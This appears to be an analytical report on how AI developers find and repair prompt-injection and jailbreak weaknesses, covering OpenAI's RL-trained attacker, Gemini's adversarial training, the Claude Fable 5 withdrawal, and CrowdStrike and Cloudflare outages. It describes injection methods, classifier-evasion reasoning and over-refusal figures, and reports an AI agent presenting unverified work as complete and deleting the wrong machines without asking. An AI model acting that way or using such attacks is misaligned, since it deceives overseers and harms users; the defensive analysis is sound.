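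OpenAI searches for prompt injections with a second language model, the attacker, which it trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries many attacks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning suits attacks on agents because a harmful task may take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and only the end result shows whether the attack worked.

Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times. In OpenAI's published example, the attacker placed an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

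OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. The records also show where to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards. OpenAI released a retrained model to all Atlas users as part of the December update. The company says it can also put techniques seen in real attacks through the same loop.

Retraining an agent and updating its monitors probably take different amounts of time. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) says the company can quickly update its monitors, which are separate AI systems that detect and block injections. An updated monitor could therefore protect the agent temporarily while the agent is being retrained.

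In its account, OpenAI calls the loop rapid but does not say when it discovered the attacks or how long the repair took. It also reports no attack success rate before or after the update, and no measure of the effect on ordinary tasks, such as whether the retrained agent ignores legitimate instructions in a colleague's e-mail more often.

### The value of seeing the agent's reasoning

An outsider usually sees only the agent's actions. OpenAI's attacker also sees the reasoning that the agent writes before acting, which the company does not disclose to users. If an attack fails, this reasoning may show whether the agent overlooked the injection, recognised it as malicious or nearly followed it. That gives the attacker much more information about what to change than the failure alone.

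The advantage would shrink if the written reasoning became a poorer guide to behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that monitors with access to a model's reasoning judged its behaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions. But in some cases GPT-5.6 Sol planned to be open about a failed task and then presented unverified work as complete. In September 2026, OpenAI raised further concerns about monitoring the reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. An agent that has mistaken an injection for a real instruction has no such reason to hide its thinking, so attack discovery may suffer less.

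Outsiders may also be able to find successful attacks without seeing the model's reasoning. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested three automated search methods on an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.0. The most effective method used only the model's outputs, yet it succeeded almost every time in nearly all settings. It generally needed fewer queries than the other two, which also used the probabilities behind the outputs. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than ten dollars.

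### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind report many of the measurements missing from OpenAI's account of Atlas. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail or calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if Gemini passes on private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker does not know this information in advance, so the same injection has to work in many different conversations.

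To train Gemini 2.5, researchers at Google DeepMind first generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as e-mail. They then used search methods to find successful injections and another method to expand these into many thousands. To get correct responses for training, they added a warning to the model's prompt and kept only answers that ignored the injection and completed the user's request. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool.

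They then repeated the searches on the new model. The table gives the attack success rate (%) of the best injection each method found.

| Search method | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search using only outputs | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| One model proposes, another criticises | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
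| Adding random text | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is 47 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 53%. An attacker can also choose the best method, which still worked 94.6% of the time for the calendar tool. That method needed 2,160 queries to find its best injection, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0, so the training did not make this attack harder to find.

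The new model looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On a separate set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test. KataGo's repairs also held only against old attacks.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Better instruction-following can make a model easier to hijack, so the training may have helped more than the table shows.

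Shi and colleagues report that the training did not noticeably harm general ability. The trained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which put it level with other leading models. This rules out a large loss of quality, but the paper gives no score for the same model without the training. A chatbot leaderboard would also be unlikely to show that an agent had become too suspicious of ordinary e-mails.

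A much simpler defence worked better on the calendar test. Adding a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved content, cut the best attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8% without retraining. Using the warning with Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning could stop users from sharing information with people they trust, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against more complex attacks.

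They do not report a recovery time either. Google DeepMind had been testing successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and this repair came in a new model.

### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI published more detailed results in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker built from GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defending models, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, as KataGo's adversaries had. Training with many defenders produced more varied attacks.

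OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

They then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The system card compares models on two sets of known attacks. The figures are the percentage of attacks resisted, and the dash marks a missing result.

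| Model | Injections through connected apps | Stronger injections through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 91.0 |

The announcement emphasises the more impressive finding that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat to override the instructions of the company that runs the service. A browser agent mainly faces indirect injections, which are hidden in pages and messages, so the 9% failure rate implied by the table's last column is more relevant to it. That rate, though, comes from a deliberately difficult test run without the safeguards around the model.

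Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they left agentic coding tasks out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. Attacks written by human contestants all failed, but these were old attacks rerun, the kind of test that had been too favourable to Gemini 2.5.

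GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which is a harder test than replaying old ones, but its training had included only models up to GPT-5.5. The obvious next test is to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, since KataGo's nine-round defender also looked safe until its last adversary was trained further.

OpenAI says the training left ordinary capabilities unaffected and that it checked for excessive refusals, but the announcement gives no figures for either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. This comparison measures progress between model releases, not the time taken to repair any one attack.

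### Other measurements from 2026

The success rate of prompt injections against Anthropic's agents varies greatly with the task and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

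Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in July 2026. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

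Safeguards around the model can provide much of the protection, and developers can improve them without waiting for a new model. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Replacing the old safeguards with the improved ones also lowered the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9%.

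Outside testers still find weaknesses. In June 2026, six months after OpenAI's Atlas update, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4.

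### Limits on access and action

OpenAI argues that finding attacks earlier and fixing them faster makes attacks more expensive and so reduces real-world risk. Results from its later models support the claim that attacks become more expensive. The effect on real-world risk is harder to establish, since OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection widely.

Critics accept that training helps but doubt that it can be enough. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that automated testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He wants clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that Britain's National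 Cyber Security Centre likewise advised organisations to limit the impact of attacks because they might never be able to prevent them all. The case for such limits is stronger at scale, since an injection that works 1% of the time will still succeed about 100 times if 10,000 agents read it.

OpenAI's Atlas agent has a logged-out mode in which it cannot access the user's accounts, so an injection cannot make it read private e-mail. This mode suits holiday research but not writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an e-mail. In its account of the resignation example, OpenAI does not explain why this step failed to stop the letter.

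One possible weakness is that the model itself may determine when to request confirmation. GPT-5.6 follows a confirmation policy written into its instructions, which OpenAI can update quickly. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% for financial transactions and 99% for high-stakes messages. But an injection that misleads the model about its task might also cause it to skip confirmation.

Separate software can enforce a limit regardless of what the model outputs. Microsoft's FIDES, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, controls how information flows through an agent. Such a system might refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted web page. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with a related design, CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system. These limits need no retraining when someone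 finds a new wording for an injection, but they make the agent less useful, because users sometimes do want to send a document to an address on a web page.

A limit also has to be strict enough to prevent losses. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed.

Agents can also weaken existing protections, such as the browser rule that normally stops one website from reading a user's data on another. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026, and in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent fetch data from other sites.

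Unlike training against injections, restricting permissions also limits the damage from an agent's own mistakes. During internal use at OpenAI, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. An agent with permission to change only the named machines could not have done this.

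## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and its new classifier

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for all users worldwide, three days after releasing it. The US government had learned of a way past the model's safeguards and imposed export controls. The model came back with a retrained safety classifier. The government, rather than Anthropic, decided when it could return.

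### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. A few trusted security partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic has no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspends both for everyone. |
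| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with the new classifier. |

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, longer than it takes to retrain a classifier. In 2025, Anthropic built and evaluated its retrained biology classifier in under three hours, although release could take days. In June 2026, the company also had to review the evidence with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass, and agree terms for the model's return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic does not say when the new classifier was ready,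 so the training and testing time is unknown.

Because the model was suspended, the public version was exposed to the technique for three days at most. Recovery took much longer, about 19 days if Anthropic learned of the technique on about 12 June. Withdrawal is the quickest way to end exposure, but it also blocks every harmless request until the model returns.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. Bove reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies received it in the last week of June. For these users, the government evidently accepted restricted access in place of a stronger classifier.

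### What the bypass obtained

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code.

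The administration justified the order on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. The fear had some basis, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Officials who heard of a bypass three days after the release could not easily know whether a similar one would give access to the more dangerous abilities. Personal relations may also have mattered. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes a news report in which a source close to the administration suggested that officials felt dismissed and that a change of attitude might settle the matter.

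Anthropic objected that the government should not recall a widely used product over one narrow bypass, and said that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, to get her opinion. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote. She thought the researchers had made the kind of requests that defenders need to make. She said the company was not paying her. Amazon told Fortune that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

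The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is less informative about what the same technique could have obtained with more effort. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had a strong interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that judgement concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than the severity of this bypass.

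### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic calls the bypass minor because it worked only on requests in what the company calls the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but the classifiers block them anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

A margin can also protect against a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they appear, and only those scoring 60 or more are worrying. With a cutoff at 60, a disguise that lowers every score by 20 points lets through dangerous requests that would normally score between 60 and 79. With a cutoff at 30, the same disguise lets through only requests that would normally score between 30 and 49, which are probably harmless. However, the lower cutoff also blocks every undisguised request scoring between 30 and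 59. To get past it, a universal jailbreak would need to lower the scores of many kinds of dangerous request to below 30.

After the model's return, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
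| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

Under this scheme, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was low-risk. The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive, but the scheme lists exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. It therefore seems that the classifiers should have blocked the demonstration, even if it did little to help an attacker.

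### The repair and its unmeasured cost

The new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic published no result for altered versions of the technique, and the repairs in RapidResponseBench and KataGo both did worse against attacks they had not been trained on. On 29 July, FAR.AI published the tests in which it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That result is more reassuring, but the tests looked for broad failures and might have missed a narrow bypass like Amazon's.

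Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many legitimate requests it blocks for each misuse it prevents.

Critics of the order would have expected the increase. In mid-June, Willison quoted an assessment that the prompts had worked because they were defensive, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A classifier leaves the model's abilities intact, but it has the same difficulty telling a defender's request from an attacker's.

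When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A person who tried the Amazon technique after 1 July might therefore have received much the same information from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards blocked the request. The repair satisfied the government's concern about Fable 5, but it probably did little to limit what attackers could learn.

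### What the launch safeguards cost users

There are better measurements of the original safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers many people who never ask about biology or security. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers before the withdrawal:

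- Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in its general index to Opus 4.8.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8.
- Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

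Vals AI also tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of all models tested. With each refusal counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. About 40% of the correct answers in the first score therefore came from Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

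How much a block affected a user depended on what happened next. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback was automatic, and a science student might hardly have noticed. A company using the API received no answer unless it had set up a fallback. Some of the harm was commercial. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

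Fallbacks can also make a system less robust. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published results, describes tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, with the production safeguards switched on. In one test with a strong attacker, the system sent 64% of requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack came from those requests. None of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself let an attack succeed. In a computer-use test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback. These counts do not measure how much the fallback itself contributed, because the classifier picks out the most suspicious requests and the fallback model may have faced harder attacks. They do show that a weaker model may still answer a request the classifier has blocked. Anthropic similarly noted that the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

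### Narrowing the classifiers

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It judged that frustrating biologists and medical users was better than risking a catastrophe.

Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August, 59 days after launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff first rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, setting out permitted uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, they generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still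 go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But Anthropic does not report the share of harmful requests missed before or after the change, which is needed to judge the update. The detailed new rules make a real improvement plausible, but raising the old classifier's cutoff could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, though it would then have missed more harmful requests.

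A change to the cybersecurity classifiers followed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026) reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says the classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. If so, Anthropic had more than reversed the July increase, at least overall. It had also widened the safety margin again because the new model was more capable. It could do both because it counts only blocks outside the intended range as false positives, so blocking a harmless request inside the margin does not count.

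Part of the improvement for users came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, while exploits still trigger the safeguards. So less than three months after the withdrawal, Anthropic was openly allowing much of what the reported bypass had obtained.

The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, none of them about cybersecurity. paddo reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of the cyber safeguards. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The released safeguards may also reduce performance less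 than the version tested.

This resembles what the invented company did when it released a broad fix and later replaced it with a careful one, but here the broad stage lasted two months instead of 20 hours. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it still kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes.

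### Severity levels and deadlines

Anthropic argued that the June dispute arose partly because developers and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
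- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The July 2026 draft adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because no repair is available in the near term, so a slow recovery can raise a jailbreak's severity level.

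Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero. Anthropic found that weaker models could match the results of the Amazon bypass. By the same reasoning, the bypass would also score at or near zero on Anthropic's proposed scale, even though it led to a worldwide suspension.

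The comparison with other tools makes sense for deciding which repair to do first. But if several companies' models all provide the same dangerous ability, each company can point to the others, and no single jailbreak gets a high score. A government concerned about the total risk might reasonably want a different measure.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise does not limit total recovery time, because confirmation may come well after discovery and the promise sets no deadline for a working repair. The July draft describes the severity levels in detail but sets no response time for any of them.

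Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that by November an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had taken up the idea and proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. A severity score helps a company decide what to repair first, but the company needs a separate commitment to set repair deadlines.

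### Pressure from governments and outside researchers

At present, developers mostly set their own deadlines for updating safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and co-authors complain that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so outsiders without such contacts probably fare worse.

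The export-control order put far more pressure on Anthropic than any researcher could, and led to a new classifier within 19 days for a weakness the company considered minor. But such pressure may also discourage disclosure. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government, or might keep more models to themselves. A company that fears a recall also has less reason to look hard for its own weaknesses, which would lengthen exposure windows even if recovery times fell.

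Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Outside testing should catch bad fixes, though it could delay good ones if Anthropic waits for the results.

A recent complaint suggests that Anthropic may still fail to follow up on smaller reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of 5 December that cites IEEE Spectrum, relays a security researcher's account of seven jailbreaks described in July, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked the reports "resolved", but that one of the jailbreaks, Inception, later worked again with the same prompts, and that the company did not answer further messages. A notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities,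 lists Claude among several services affected by Inception. The notice supports the original finding, but the claim that the weakness persists rests on the researcher's word.

The complaint concerns Claude's general safeguards, not the June bypass. If it is accurate, those safeguards never recovered from Inception, whatever the status of the report. Rerunning the reported prompts before closing a case would catch such failures with little effort.

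## Fast security updates that took services down

Anthropic's July classifier blocked more harmless requests, but Fable 5 kept running. A security update can also stop the service it protects, and accuracy figures don't include such outages because testers measure accuracy only on inputs that the system answers. CrowdStrike, which protects computers against attack, and Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, have published detailed reports on three such failures, none of them caused by an attacker. In each case, the company sent out a change to its defences by a fast route that skipped the staged release it used for ordinary software.

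### A missing input at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the core of the operating system so it can start before malware does, but if that part crashes, the whole computer crashes too.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the company's sensor. New versions of the sensor, which include its machine-learning models, go first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers may stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content consists of patterns that analysts write to recognise suspicious behaviour. It lets the company keep up with new threats, but it skipped those stages.

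Each pattern follows a template that lists the inputs, or pieces of information, the pattern can examine. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a template for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template listed 21 inputs but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because their patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never looked it up. The first four patterns that customers received also accepted any value for that input.

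On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One of them required a particular value for the 21st input. An automatic validator approved it because the validator was also built for 21 inputs. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it, so it tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed Windows. Nobody had tried the new pattern in a real sensor before release.

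In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike attributed the failure to problematic content and a bug in the validator. Its later analysis suggests that the pattern was valid under the template's definition, so the main error was in the software that read it. The failure did not involve a retrained model. CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as separate from the sensor's AI.

A CrowdStrike update sent more than eight million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of sensors were back online ten days later.

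### Two Cloudflare outages in 17 days

Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request to a website is to be automated. Websites can use the scores to block bots. The model relies on a file listing the features it should use. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the detector could react to new kinds of bot (Cloudflare, 2025).

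On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that built its bot-detection feature file to return duplicate entries. The file usually held about 60 features, but it grew past 200, the most that the software had reserved memory for. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its account is incomplete on this point. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software could not handle the error and stopped serving pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also turned away many people.

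The file was wrong, and the software should have rejected it and kept using the previous one. Cloudflare had not checked the file as strictly as it would have checked a customer's file.

An automatic test detected the failure within three minutes, but finding the cause took much longer. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, adds that the company's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed.

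That plan describes the November change as an automatic update to the classifier, but the original report describes a refreshed list of features and does not mention new training. The change is still the closest of the three cases to a retrained model, and a newly trained classifier sent out the same way could fail the same way.

The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. *Cloudflare Outage Linked to Emergency Patch for New React Vulnerability* (Verma, 2025) reported that day that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Cloudflare's firewall had a rule against it, but the firewall inspected at most the first 128 kilobytes of a request. React applications commonly accept up to a megabyte, so Cloudflare began raising the limit (Cloudflare, 2025).

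It raised the limit gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which changes settings across the whole network within seconds. They used an emergency switch that nobody had ever applied to this type of rule. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old bug then made it try to read the rule's missing results and return an error.

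The December outage came from an error in the software that processes rules. The rule against the React flaw was not at fault, and the outage did not involve a retrained model either. Releasing the second change gradually would probably have limited the damage. Cloudflare had promised gradual releases for such settings after the November outage but had not finished the work.

According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the larger inspection limit caused a surge of false positives from existing rules, and the company went back to 128 kilobytes for its largest customers unless they asked for more. The protective change would therefore have blocked legitimate traffic even if the testing tool had caused no outage.

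| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began (UTC) | 04:09 | 11:28 | 08:47 |
| First automatic alarm | Not published | 11:31 | 08:50 |
| Faulty change reversed | 05:27 | 14:30 | 09:12 |
| Service restored | About 99% of sensors after ten days | 17:06 | 09:12 |
| Scale | Over 8 million Windows systems | Most core traffic | About 28% of web traffic |

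These outages can be roughly compared with wrongly blocked requests. Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all of it for seven minutes. With steady traffic, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would take about five days to block as many requests. If half of Cloudflare's traffic failed for the three hours before the main repair in November, blocking as many requests would take about two months. This comparison probably understates the harm of an outage, because an outage affects all of a website's users at once and trying again does not help.

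An outage can also weaken security. Some organisations may have routed traffic around Cloudflare in November to get their websites back, which would also have removed its filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such organisations, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

### How long a patch should wait

The choice between installing a repair quickly and waiting for others to test it is an old one. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled it for a system administrator who has just received a patch. The risk of a break-in grows while the patch waits. The risk that the patch is faulty falls, because other people install it and report problems. The administrator should install it at the earliest time t when

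$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}}+e_{\text{patch}}\;\le\;p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

Here p_fail is the probability that the patch is faulty although nobody has yet reported it, and p_breach is the probability of a break-in if the patch is not installed. The costs are e_recover for recovering from a faulty patch, e_patch for installing it and e_breach for recovering from a break-in. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a faulty patch, the rule becomes

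$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\;\le\;C\,p_{\text{breach}}(t)$$

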